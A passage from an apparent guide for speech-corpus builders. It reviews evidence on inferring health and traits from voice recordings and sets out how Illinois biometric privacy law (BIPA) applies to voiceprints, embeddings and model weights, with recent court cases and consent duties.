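The evidence is stronger for dementia. For *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, Blazquez-Folch, Calm and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,320 patients at a memory clinic in Barcelona for about three minutes each. The patients described a picture, named as many animals as they could in a minute and recalled a pleasant experience. Their models achieved an AUC of up to 0.94 in separating people with Alzheimer's dementia from people who had memory complaints but normal test results. For mild cognitive impairment, the AUC was 0.82.

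In the comparison that produced the 0.94, the people with dementia averaged 81 years old and seven years of education, while those with normal test results averaged 66 and twelve. Blazquez-Folch and colleagues found little sign that the models relied on age or education, but a test on people of similar age would be more convincing. The most informative measures came from verbal fluency, which the one-minute animal-naming task tests directly. Podcasts rarely include such a task, so these results probably overstate what the large corpus would reveal.

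Lima and colleagues took a classifier developed on recordings of picture descriptions and tested it, unchanged, on new people. On the original test set, it detected 69% of affected people (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 83% of unaffected people (its specificity). It did about as well overall on 54 recordings from another collection. Among 22 residents of retirement homes, its specificity dropped to 52.5%, so it wrongly flagged almost half of the unaffected residents. That group was tiny, included Spanish speakers whose words the team translated into English, and had milder impairment than the patients in the training data.

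Depression research has mostly consisted of small pilot studies in controlled settings, according to Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*. One widely used dataset contains 275 interviews, 66 of them with people who scored as depressed on a questionnaire. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy comparable to that of a standard depression questionnaire. The speakers described their past week or counted from one to ten. According to the paper, the sample was not very diverse.

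### Detecting illness in silence

Jouaiti and Ma removed the speech from several clinical datasets and trained classifiers on the remaining gaps. On the 275 depression interviews, one classifier scored 0.74 out of 1 both with the full audio and with the gaps alone. Always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so neither result is impressive. On a dataset of slurred speech with only 15 speakers, a classifier scored 0.90 with the gaps and 0.87 with the full recordings. Breathing sounds may explain a little of this, but a more likely explanation is that the patients' recordings differed from the others in background noise, equipment or distance from the microphone.

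Recording everyone in the same room does not remove other differences between patients and healthy participants. *A Machine Learning Approach to Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* used recordings of 203 people, all made in a hospital room with one model of tablet. But 56% of the patients were men, compared with 39% of the healthy group, and a classifier could exploit that difference unless the researchers corrected for it.

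### The British COVID-19 study

The way researchers recruit participants can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, analysed recordings from 67,842 people in Britain, of whom 23,514 had tested positive for the virus. A classifier given a recording of each person speaking a sentence reached an AUC of 0.846. This result seemed to support earlier research, in which 44 of 93 papers reported scores above 0.90.

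However, many participants came from the national testing programme, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Among participants, the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66, compared with an estimated 0.15 in the general population. The classifier could therefore do well by detecting people who sounded ill, whatever the cause.

To remove this advantage, the team built a test set that matched infected and uninfected people by age group, gender and symptoms. The AUC fell to 0.619. Even this may be too high, because the recording environment or unreported symptoms could still have helped the classifier. In a simulated general population, a model using questionnaire data on symptoms and demographics reached an AUC of 0.757, and the audio classifier 0.733. Combining them raised the AUC only to 0.787.

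The classifier was a poor test for COVID-19, but it could still threaten privacy, because an employer who wants to know which callers sound ill does not need to know which virus they have. But a classifier that only recognises a clinic's microphone reveals nothing about a podcast guest's health. Anyone building a corpus therefore needs to know what a classifier detects as well as how accurate it is.

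### Why most positive results can be wrong

Suppose a company screens the 500,000 speakers in the large corpus for a disease that 1% of them have, using a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 99,000 | 103,000 |
| Cleared | 1,000 | 396,000 | 397,000 |

The share of positive results that are correct is 4,000 / 103,000, or about 4%. In general:

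correct share = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same classifier would be much more useful in a clinic where 20% of patients had the disease, because half of its positive results would be correct. With the accuracy Lima and colleagues measured in the retirement homes, only about 1.5% of positive results would be correct if 1% of people had the disease.

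### How a weak inference can still cause harm

An insurer could profit from this classifier by charging higher premiums to everyone it flags, because the flagged group has almost four times the average rate of the disease. But about 96% of the people paying extra would not have the disease, and they would probably never find out why their premiums had risen. The 4,000 correct results could also do harm by exposing an illness that the speaker had kept private or did not know about.

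Combining weak inferences about a speaker, such as age, accent and profession, can also narrow the search for that person. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this risk alongside the usual risk that someone will match two recordings to the same speaker. It notes that software can still infer some attributes after anonymisation, partly because some methods deliberately preserve emotion.

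### Old recordings and later models

After a recording is made, methods for analysing it improve and people can add new labels. The same paper released gender, age, accent and profession labels for VoxCeleb2, an existing collection for speaker recognition. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*, which describes the British recordings, suggests further uses in sound-based health research and notes that 11% of participants reported asthma. Researchers are also looking beyond clinical tasks. *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls* describes a search for early signs of Parkinson's in the ordinary calls of 77 people followed for two years.

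A speaker who agrees to a recording today cannot know everything it will reveal to better software in ten years. But no model can recover a detail that the microphone missed or compression destroyed, or detect a feeling that left no trace in the voice or words.

Keeping the audio private may not stop others from inferring a speaker's traits either. In federated training, devices keep their recordings and share only the resulting changes in the model's weights. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) reports that an attacker could use those changes to distinguish younger from older adults and native from non-native accents with 80–100% accuracy. Accuracy in telling two emotions apart ranged from 46% to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

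### Listing the inferences a corpus permits

The builder can make this inventory before collecting any speech, then test it on a pilot sample:

1. List everything that the project will keep or share, including audio, transcripts, speaker embeddings, audio tokens, model updates and metadata.
2. For each item, list what someone might infer about the speaker's background, emotions and health. Include other people and places audible in the recording.
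3. Find the best study of each inference that tested new speakers, preferably in new recording conditions. Note its sample size, accuracy, language and speaking task. Grade the inference as possible now, possible in test conditions or unsupported.
4. Test the most important inferences on volunteers who have agreed to this and supplied the correct answers. Do not screen other speakers for illness, because the results would be new health data about them.
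5. Repeat the test with only the silences, only the transcripts and only the metadata. If silence works as well as speech, the classifier is probably detecting the recording conditions. Keep each person's clips out of either the training set or the test set, since *Sounds of COVID-19* shows that using the same people in both inflates accuracy.
6. Calculate how many speakers in the full corpus each inference would flag correctly and incorrectly.
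7. Decide whether to leave out the material, restrict access, prohibit the use or tell speakers about the risk. Later sections cover European limits on health data and emotion recognition, and separate consent for clinical recordings.
8. Date the inventory, and repeat it before each release and each new use.

For the small corpus, suppose that the paid speakers read sentences aloud and chat about everyday topics. The first version of the inventory might look like this:

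| Inference | Main source | Grade | Material that would make it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Audio | Possible now | Any clear speech |
| Age group and accent | Audio | Possible now, with errors | Longer recordings |
| Emotion as others hear it | Audio and transcript | Possible now, with errors | Expressive speech |
| Felt valence | Transcript | Possible in test conditions | Personal stories |
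| Felt activation | Audio | Unsupported | None known |
| Coughing or hoarseness | Audio | Possible now | Requested coughs or long vowels |
| Parkinson's disease | Audio | Possible in test conditions | Long vowels or repeated syllables |
| Cognitive decline | Audio and transcript | Possible in test conditions | Picture descriptions or lists of animals |
| Depression | Audio and transcript | Possible in test conditions | Accounts of the past week |

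The last column shows the builder what to leave out. A transcription model can learn from ordinary sentences, so there is little reason to ask 4,000 people to name animals for a minute or describe how their week has been.

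## Deciding whether Illinois law treats training audio as a voiceprint

An inventory shows a builder what someone could learn from a speech corpus. If any of the recordings come from Illinois, the builder has to decide whether BIPA treats anything on that list as a voiceprint, a term the legislature did not define. Federal judges have mostly asked whether the data could identify someone, but they have not settled when an ordinary recording meets that test.

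### What the statute covers

Section 10 of BIPA, the Illinois General Assembly's *Definitions*, limits biometric identifiers to fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of "hand or face geometry". It separately defines biometric information as "any information, regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", that is based on a biometric identifier and "used to identify an individual".

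The section also lists things that are not biometric identifiers, including photographs, writing samples, demographic data and information captured from a patient in a health care setting. Audio recordings are not on that list. A plaintiff could argue that the legislature would have listed recordings, as it did photographs, if it had wanted to exclude them. A defendant could answer that it didn't need to exclude them, because nobody would call a recording a voiceprint.

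Dictionary definitions help the defendant a little. In a court filing discussed below, Google (2026) quotes *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines a voiceprint as a pattern made by a machine that measures vocal sounds "for the purpose of identifying an individual speaker". The pattern consists of "curved lines and whorls", which fits a printed chart of sound better than a list of 256 numbers. Google also cites a 2017 opinion by the Illinois attorney general, which treats a voiceprint as a measured characteristic that identifies a person.

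That leaves three possible readings. Under the broadest, Maria Keller's saved phone message is already a voiceprint because people can recognise her from it. A narrower reading requires data capable of identifying her, such as a speaker embedding computed from the message. The narrowest requires the company to have used such data to identify her.

### Zellmer v. Meta

The main appeals ruling is about faces, but its reasoning extends to voices. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him there. He sued the company, now called Meta, for taking his biometric identifiers without consent. The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

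According to Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook's software found a face in a new photograph, cropped and straightened it, and computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image of the face. The software compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, and suggested a name if one matched. It deleted the signature a fraction of a second after creating it, whether or not it found a match. Facebook made templates only for its users, so it had none of Zellmer, who was not a user.

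The trial judge had ruled for Meta because he thought Facebook could not possibly get consent from every stranger in a user's photograph. The appeal judges rejected this reasoning. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data, so it covers people who have no relationship with the company, and Illinois courts apply clear statutory language even when the consequences are harsh. This part of the ruling matters most for the builder of the large corpus, because having no practical way to contact a podcast's guests does not excuse the builder from obtaining their releases.

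Meta won anyway, for a different reason. The judges rejected Zellmer's argument that every scan of face geometry counts as a biometric identifier because it is on the statutory list. They reasoned that an identifier is something that identifies and that everything on the list is unique to a person, so a listed item counts only if it can identify someone. They did not require the company to have used it to identify anyone. Nelson approved *Hazlitt v. Apple*, an earlier Illinois decision against Apple, and summarised its position as "BIPA applies if it could."

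The remaining question was whether face signatures could identify people who did not use Facebook. A Meta product manager testified in writing that they could not, and that nobody could reverse-engineer the numbers. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict a person's age and gender. The judges answered that gender only narrows the possibilities to about half the population, and noted that the system had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. Because he had no evidence that the signatures could identify him, they upheld summary judgment for Meta, which is a decision without trial when no important fact is in dispute.

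Relying on that outcome would be risky for a speech developer. A speaker embedding is also a string of numbers, but a developer can recognise the speaker by comparing it with another embedding, without reverse-engineering it. Facebook had no template of Zellmer to compare and deleted the signature at once. A developer who keeps embeddings of a well-known broadcaster can quickly find a named recording of her online to compare them with. The judges also limited their conclusion to the evidence in the case and declined to decide whether making and almost immediately deleting an identifier counts as collecting it.

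The Ninth Circuit's ruling also does not bind Illinois courts, because the Illinois Supreme Court has the last word on what the statute means. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that lawyers do not ordinarily regard the Ninth Circuit as the leading authority on an Illinois statute, and that other courts might distinguish the case.

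### Delgado v. Meta

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued Meta in August 2023. She had dictated texts, sent voice messages and made calls through Meta's Messenger app, and alleged that Meta had taken her voiceprint in the process. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

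Meta argued that Delgado had described only recordings of her voice and had not claimed that Meta used them to identify her. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the second argument. She followed several Illinois federal judges who had held that a voiceprint is data that could identify someone. One of those rulings, *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, concerned the restaurant chain's voice assistant.

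Illston did not decide whether a recording alone can be a voiceprint, because Delgado had alleged more than recording. Delgado pointed to a patent that Meta obtained in 2020 on recognising users by their voiceprints, and to a Meta privacy notice about voice recordings "which may be used to identify you". Illston found the allegations plausible enough for the case to continue, although a patent does not prove that a company uses the invention.

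The next dispute was over evidence. Delgado wanted to know what Meta's technology could do with voice recordings. According to Illston's *Order re: Discovery Dispute* of January 2025, Meta objected that this was outside BIPA. It argued that a recording was not a voiceprint just because software could use it to "create" other data that could identify someone. Illston left that legal question, the hardest in the case, for later, but ordered Meta to describe what its technology could do, including technology it had not set up for Illinois users.

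There are good arguments for and against treating a recording as a voiceprint under BIPA. Anyone with a clear recording can run it through a publicly available embedding network. If that is enough to make the recording a voiceprint, almost every voicemail and podcast is one, and the legislature's choice of the word "voiceprint" makes little sense. But if only finished embeddings count, a company could store millions of named recordings without a single release, and BIPA would apply only once the company computed the embeddings, which it could do whenever it wanted.

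In May 2026, Illston denied Meta summary judgment. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she unsealed the decision in June, and that she found a genuine dispute about whether Meta could identify Delgado from her uploaded recordings. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, reports that Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that estimate probable matches. It adds that Illston also rejected Meta's argument that no voiceprint exists until a user formally enrols by submitting a voice sample tied to a name, and that she expressly declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint.

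The role of the account links is puzzling. If a company files a message under Maria Keller's name, the name, not her voice, identifies her. If that made the recording a voiceprint, nearly every labelled recording would be one. The link matters much more when the company also has matching software, because it can then use the named recording as a reference to find her in unnamed ones. The ruling leaves it to a jury to decide what Meta could actually do, so it does not establish that Meta made voiceprints.

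Meta then sought permission for an immediate appeal. Illston refused in July, reasoning that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the case was still going in September. That headline refers to a separate suit, which a judge dismissed because the plaintiff had authorised Meta to use his voice data.

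### From recordings to model weights

Neither *Zellmer* nor *Delgado* settles how BIPA applies to a training corpus, so the table is a prediction. Its middle column applies the test from those two cases, and the last column shows what would change if a higher court adopted the narrowest reading.

| Data | If the ability to identify is enough | If the company must actually identify someone |
|---|---|---|
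| Transcript | Not covered | Not covered |
| Recording | Disputed, with more risk if the company also has names and matching software | Not covered unless someone matches the voice |
| Speaker embedding, kept | Probably covered | Covered once someone matches it to a person |
| Speaker embedding, deleted at once | Undecided | Not covered unless someone matches it first |
| Audio tokens that preserve the voice | Arguable | Not covered unless someone matches the voice |
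| Model weights | Arguable if tests show that the model retains the speaker | Probably not covered |

A stored embedding is the clearest case of a voiceprint, because engineers train embedding networks to tell people apart. *Zellmer* sets no minimum accuracy. A prediction of gender is not enough, but a good embedding distinguishes people far more precisely. Courts will probably not require perfect accuracy, since fingerprint matching is also imperfect.

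Tokens are harder to classify as voiceprints or not, because a company would have to turn them back into sound, or train a network to read the voice from them, before it could recognise anyone. Meta raised the same problem in its objection about data that could be used to create other data.

A plaintiff could argue that a model's weights are a voiceprint, which would require evidence that they can identify her. She could instead argue that they are biometric information because the developer derived them from her embedding. But biometric information must be "used to identify an individual", and a developer normally uses the weights to transcribe or generate speech.

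### The suits by journalists, podcasters and narrators

In May 2026, seven Illinois residents who speak for a living sued nine companies over voice models. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the Chicago broadcaster Carol Marin, the podcaster Yohance Lacour and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. They seek to represent everyone in the same position.

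The *Complaint* (2026) against Meta, by the law firm Loevy & Loevy, alleges that Meta trained several speech models, including its generator Voicebox, on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech that included the plaintiffs' public recordings. It alleges that, to train the models, Meta extracted a mathematical representation of each speaker's pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm, and that this representation is a voiceprint. The plaintiffs say the voiceprints are now "encoded in the parameters" of the models, which reproduce them in the speech they generate, so Meta cannot delete them as it would delete a database entry. They want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the data.

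Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) makes the same central allegation, that Google collected voiceprints without written notice or releases.

Much of the complaint against Meta is about whether the company knowingly broke the law. Meta had paid $650 million to settle earlier claims over face recognition, and it reportedly paid celebrities such as Judi Dench millions of dollars to license their voices. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta withheld an automatic voice-translation feature only in Illinois and Texas, which both have biometric laws. If true, these facts would help show that Meta acted knowingly, but they are not evidence that it extracted a voiceprint from any plaintiff's recordings.

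The claim about the weights needs evidence that the model retains Marin's or Dorcus's voice. Voicebox's ability to copy a voice from a two-second sample, which the plaintiffs cite, does not show this, because generators can do the same with people outside their training data. The tests described earlier found clear traces of individual speakers only in generators fine-tuned on small datasets.

The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about what happens before training. Several of the pipelines described earlier compute speaker embeddings. If Meta or Google computed them from the plaintiffs' recordings, the embeddings could be voiceprints even if the finished model retained nothing. Other developers' pipelines make it plausible that Meta or Google did so, but only the two companies' own records could prove it.

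The complaint also appears to anticipate an obstacle from *Delgado*. BIPA separately forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from biometric data, and Illston dismissed Delgado's claim under that rule. In her view, the company had to give someone else access to the data, for example by building it so deeply into a product that customers received it too. Using voice data to improve a product was not enough. The plaintiffs now allege that Meta's product and the biometric data "are, at this point, the same thing".

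### How Google and Meta have replied

Google and Meta moved to dismiss the suits against them in late July. Drecksler (2026) summarises their arguments in *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors AI training suits*. Meta said nothing supported the claim that it had used the plaintiffs' recordings. Google said it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that the plaintiffs had alleged no facts showing that it extracts voiceprints or generates a voice the public would recognise as theirs. The plaintiffs had pleaded "on information and belief", meaning they believed the claims to be true but lacked direct knowledge, and conceded that the companies had never disclosed the sources of their training audio.

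The details are missing partly because developers keep their sources secret, so a narrator can hardly name the file that a developer used. In *Delgado*, Illston accepted pleading on information and belief because the defendant held the facts. But Delgado knew that she had sent her voice to Meta, while Marin and the others have to infer that their recordings were in the training data, on the grounds that the recordings were public and the models needed a lot of speech.

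Google had set out its position more fully in June, after independent musicians sued it and the music generator companies Suno and Uncharted Labs, alleging that the companies extracted voiceprints from their songs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists a similar suit against the Chinese company Kunlun Tech. In comments quoted on LexBlog, the law professor Matthew Kugler called such claims novel and said they might let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence, under which some copying of protected work is lawful. Google contends that federal copyright law overrides the musicians' BIPA claim. If a court agreed, the musicians could not use that claim to avoid the defence.

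Google mainly argues that the musicians identified no step at which it isolated anyone's voice. The musicians themselves say that Google anonymised the recordings, cut them up and mixed them together. Google compares the case to *Martell v. X*, in which the same judge, Sunil Harjani, dismissed a claim about software that computed a digital code for each uploaded photograph, because a code for a whole photograph did not imply a scan of the faces in it. The comparison works for a model that learns from songs without speaker labels, but it would fail for a pipeline that computes speaker embeddings, because those measure the individual voice.

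Google also points to Magenta RealTime, a related music model whose 800 million weights anyone can download. It argues that if the weights contained voiceprints, the musicians could have found one. This argument has limited force because nobody would expect to find a singer by looking through unlabelled weights, and because Magenta RealTime is not the product at issue. Still, the musicians could have tested the public model's output, and Google says they did not identify any recognisable singer in it.

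Google relies on *Zellmer* to argue that, even if it had extracted some representation of a voice, the musicians have not shown that it could tell whose voice it was. It adds that holding data from which a company could make a voiceprint is not the same as collecting one, which is essentially the objection Meta raised in *Delgado*. The musicians had cited a privacy notice for ProducerAI, another Google music service, warning that its models "may extract a biometric voiceprint" from a user's vocal recording. Google responds that the notice covers only what users of that service upload. That is a fair answer about the musicians' own recordings, but the notice shows that Google recognises that a music system might extract voiceprints.

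Rulings on these motions could quickly change the analysis. In October 2026, Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* still described voiceprint litigation as "emerging". A builder who plans to rely on either side's theory should first check the court records in the Northern District of Illinois. The journalists' suits against Google and Meta are 26-cv-05436 and 26-cv-05438, and the musicians' suit against Google is 26-cv-02582.

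### Voices recorded in Illinois and processed elsewhere

Illinois courts generally apply a state statute only to events that took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, a test the state's Supreme Court used in a 2005 insurance case, *Avery v. State Farm*. With training data, the recorded speech and the alleged extraction of a voiceprint can happen in different states. For example, a developer may download a Chicago podcast in California and train on it in Oregon.

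An earlier case about faces shows how unpredictable this can be. IBM processed photographs that Illinois residents had uploaded to Flickr for a dataset called Diversity in Faces, which Google later accessed. Google argued that none of its relevant conduct took place in Illinois. The residents answered that they had uploaded the photographs there (Biometric Update, *Google argues alleged biometric privacy violations not covered by Illinois state law*). In March 2024 a judge sided with Google (Kim 2024, *Google Defeats BIPA Suit Over IBM Face Dataset, For Now*). That December the residents won permission to proceed with a narrower version of the suit (Konnath 2024, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*).

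Developers of speech models could in principle raise the same defence, although Google's June motion against the musicians has no section on it. The journalists have partly prepared for it. Their complaint against Meta covers recordings produced in Illinois, and describes Meta's Chicago office and the voice products it offers to people in the state. Those links mainly support the court's power to hear the case, which is a separate question from whether Meta did anything in Illinois that BIPA forbids.

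A choice-of-law clause in the terms of service probably won't prevent BIPA from applying. Meta's terms specified California law, and Illston applied BIPA to Delgado's claims anyway. California's privacy act protects only California residents and lets individuals sue only after a security breach, so enforcing the clause would have left Delgado without the protection that Illinois gives its citizens.

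The builder of the large corpus should therefore assume that BIPA might apply to all 10,000 Illinois speakers, wherever the servers are. Leaving those speakers out is a sensible precaution, but only if the builder can tell which speakers they are. Guessing from accents would miss some of them and needlessly exclude other people.

### A decision sequence for three tools

The builder can work through these steps before processing any audio, preferably with a lawyer who follows the Illinois cases:

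1. Check for an Illinois connection. Note where each speaker was, where people uploaded the recording and where the processing will happen. If the location is unknown, treat the recording as possibly from Illinois.
2. Check the statutory exclusions, particularly the one for patients in health care settings.
3. List every representation of the voice that the software will create, including temporary ones. Ask suppliers what their tools compute.
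4. For each item, ask whether it could identify the speaker when combined with the names, accounts, reference recordings and matching software that the builder has or could easily get. An intention not to identify anyone does not change the answer.
5. Record how long each item exists and who can access it.
6. If an item could identify the speaker, obtain a written release before creating it, or redesign the process so that the item is never created. If the answer is uncertain, do the same unless a lawyer has advised that the risk is acceptable.

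If the builder of the small corpus trains a transcription model with software that computes no speaker embeddings, the best reading is that training creates no voiceprint. The vendor Kaamel interprets *Carpenter* the same way in a post, saying that being able to produce a transcript does not by itself establish that a system collects voiceprints. But the builder also has payment records that link each recording to a name, and could run an embedding network at any time. After *Delgado*, a plaintiff could argue that this is enough. Since all 4,000 speakers are signing a consent form anyway, adding a BIPA release takes little extra work and avoids the argument.

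A voice-cloning model is a much clearer case. A developer that computes an embedding for every clip and keeps it for training, as JD.com does, should treat those embeddings as voiceprints. In the small corpus, the payment records supply the speakers' names. Many speakers in the large corpus are unnamed, but podcast descriptions often name the guests, and other recordings of them may be online. The builder has no releases from the 10,000 Illinois speakers and, under *Zellmer*, cannot argue that obtaining them was impractical. The same question arises when customers upload a sample of someone's voice to be copied, since the system may compute a new embedding from each sample.

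Whether a diarisation tool creates voiceprints depends on what remains afterwards. Suppose the tool computes embeddings for one podcast episode, groups the clips under "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and deletes the embeddings. They resemble Facebook's short-lived face signatures, but they have to last until the grouping is finished, and *Zellmer* did not decide whether creating them so briefly is lawful without consent. If the tool keeps the embeddings to recognise the host in next week's episode, or attaches names from a calendar invitation, the case for calling them voiceprints is strong. Several plaintiffs have sued the makers of meeting assistants, and a later section covers those lawsuits. A transcription developer who uses diarisation to clean a corpus faces the same risk, even if the finished model never distinguishes speakers. Processing each file separately and deleting its embeddings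 before opening the next reduces that risk, if the developer keeps a log to prove it.

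## Meeting Illinois consent duties and calculating liability

A developer whose pipeline creates voiceprints has to meet five duties in section 15 of BIPA. The legislature passed the statute in 2008 with finger scanners in grocery stores and school cafeterias in mind, and some of the duties are awkward to apply to a model that a developer may keep and copy indefinitely. Each person affected by a violation can sue for $1,000 or more.

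### Retention and destruction

Section 15(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) sets out the first duty, which is to publish a written policy for keeping and destroying voiceprints and to follow it. The company must destroy a voiceprint once it has served its initial purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

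Suppose a speaker in the small corpus finishes her last session on 1 March 2027. If the builder computed her embedding only to sort clips by speaker, the purpose ends when the sorting is finished. If the builder is training a speech generator on the embedding, the purpose probably ends when the training is finished. In either case the builder must delete the embedding by 1 March 2030, even if it plans a new version of the model for that summer.

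A podcast guest in the large corpus has never dealt with the builder, so there is no last interaction to count from. The cautious choice is to count from the day the builder computed the embedding. The retention policy should also cover people like her. The journalists' complaint in *Marin v. Meta Platforms* (Loevy & Loevy, 2026) alleges that Meta had no public retention policy for people who don't use its services.

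If the model's weights contain no voiceprint, the developer can delete the embeddings and keep the model indefinitely. If a court found that the weights contained one, the three-year limit would apply to the model as well, and a developer who had published the weights could not recall the copies. Developers therefore have a good reason to test whether a generator retains its training speakers' voices before releasing it.

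### Notice and written release

Section 15(b) requires a company, before it collects a voiceprint, to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the voiceprint, for what specific purpose and for how long, and to get a written release. The same rule covers a company that buys voiceprints or receives them in trade. A developer who licenses a corpus containing embeddings therefore needs releases, and the seller's consent form should name the buyer.

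An electronic signature is enough, and the statute defines one to include an electronic sound. A speaker could probably sign by saying "I agree" into the microphone, as long as she means it as a signature and the builder stores the clip with the notice she agreed to. The notice still has to be in writing.

BIPA lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, which is very different from the free choice described earlier. A call centre could require its agents to sign, but callers are not its employees and would need to give their own releases. The statute also exempts many financial institutions, but nothing in it extends the exemption to a developer who buys a bank's recordings.

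"To improve our services" is a poor description of a specific purpose, and "indefinitely" is hardly a length of time. A notice for the small corpus might read:

> We will compute a voiceprint from your recordings. We will use it to check that each clip contains only your voice, and to train a speech generator. We will delete the voiceprint when training ends, and no later than 1 March 2030. We will keep and distribute the trained model after that date.

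The last sentence matters if the model might retain a trace of the speaker. It is honest but may not satisfy the statute because it gives no end date for anything the weights retain.

### Profit, disclosure and security

Section 15(c) bars a company from selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from a voiceprint, even with the speaker's consent. The builder of the small, 4,000-speaker corpus must therefore remove the embeddings before selling it. Selling training records like JD.com's, which each contain an embedding, would be much harder to defend than the internal product improvement at issue in *Delgado*.

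Section 15(d) allows disclosure to complete a financial transaction the person requested, when a law, warrant or subpoena requires it, or with the person's consent. The release should therefore say who will receive the voiceprints, including cloud hosts and annotation companies. A cloud supplier is unlikely to obtain this consent for the developer. Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) alleges that Amazon's terms for its cloud biometric services name BIPA and require customers to comply with it. Publishing weights that contained a voiceprint would disclose it to everyone who downloaded them.

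Section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data with reasonable care by the standards of its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers. The builder of the small corpus holds bank details to pay people. If those are encrypted and the embeddings are kept in a shared research folder, the builder is probably breaking the law.

### The Alexa enrolment screen

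Amazon faces a class action even though it asked Alexa users for consent. Its Voice ID feature, launched in October 2017, recognises which person in a household is speaking. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Gunderson v. Amazon.com* (2025), users enrolled through a screen in the Alexa app, which explained that the feature "enables Alexa to learn your voice, recognize you when you speak" and personalise its responses. Text at the bottom asked the user to agree to the terms of use and to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". The user then spoke several phrases.

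The plaintiffs say that none of the prompts explicitly mentioned a "voiceprint", a "biometric identifier" or "biometric information". According to Loevy & Loevy, though, Amazon's documentation for two of its voice products for businesses uses the word "voiceprint" for what those products extract.

Amazon argues that people understood the screen anyway. An expert it hired found that about 87% of survey participants believed, from the disclosures, that Amazon was collecting a biometric voiceprint. The plaintiffs reply that the legal test is what a reasonable person would understand, so the participants' beliefs are irrelevant. The survey seems relevant to that test, but it does not show that Amazon met its duty to state how long it will keep the data. The wording quoted in the order gives no period, so Amazon would have to rely on the linked terms. One plaintiff, Jason Stebbins, said he did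 not know that the blue words "conditions of use" were a link.

The word "improvement" would also be a problem for anyone who copied this screen to collect training data, because it could mean either making one user's voice ID more accurate or training the company's models on all users' voices.

Judge Franklin Valderrama has not decided whether the screen was adequate. He called that question a "close call" when he let the case go ahead in 2023, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss* (2023). In November 2025 he certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. He also left for later whether Voice ID creates voiceprints at all, which Amazon disputes. He reasoned that everyone had seen the same wording, so a court could decide the consent question once for the whole class. Any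 defect in a standard form therefore affects everyone who signed it, and Amazon had acknowledged that about 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled.

He did exclude one of the three proposed class representatives. Michael Gunderson enrolled in October 2022, when he was already suing Amazon over Voice ID, so he arguably knew exactly what he was agreeing to. Courts disagree about whether such knowledge is a defence under BIPA.

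Better wording on the consent form would not have covered bystanders. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* describes an earlier plaintiff, Julia Bloom Stebbins, who never enrolled. She alleged that Alexa took her voiceprint when she spoke near Jason Stebbins's device, to check whether the voice was his. The guests and callers in the large corpus are in the same position, since nobody showed them a form.

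In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, refused to hear Amazon's appeal against the class order. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the case had not settled and that the two sides had scheduled a second mediation for 29 October.

A case against Apple could matter more to developers of transcription models. Pashman Stein Walder Hayden's *Hey Siri, Do You Have My Voiceprint?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an Illinois state court certified a class of Siri users that may exceed three million people. The plaintiffs argue that Siri's ordinary speech recognition produces numbers that could identify the speaker, whether or not Apple uses them that way. If they win, a developer who only wants transcripts may need releases. Apple objected that its records would not show who was in the class, but the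 court answered that people could swear they had used Siri in Illinois and that the parties could check this against home and internet addresses. The builder of the large corpus should not expect poor location records to prevent a class action.

### Why general terms were enough in California

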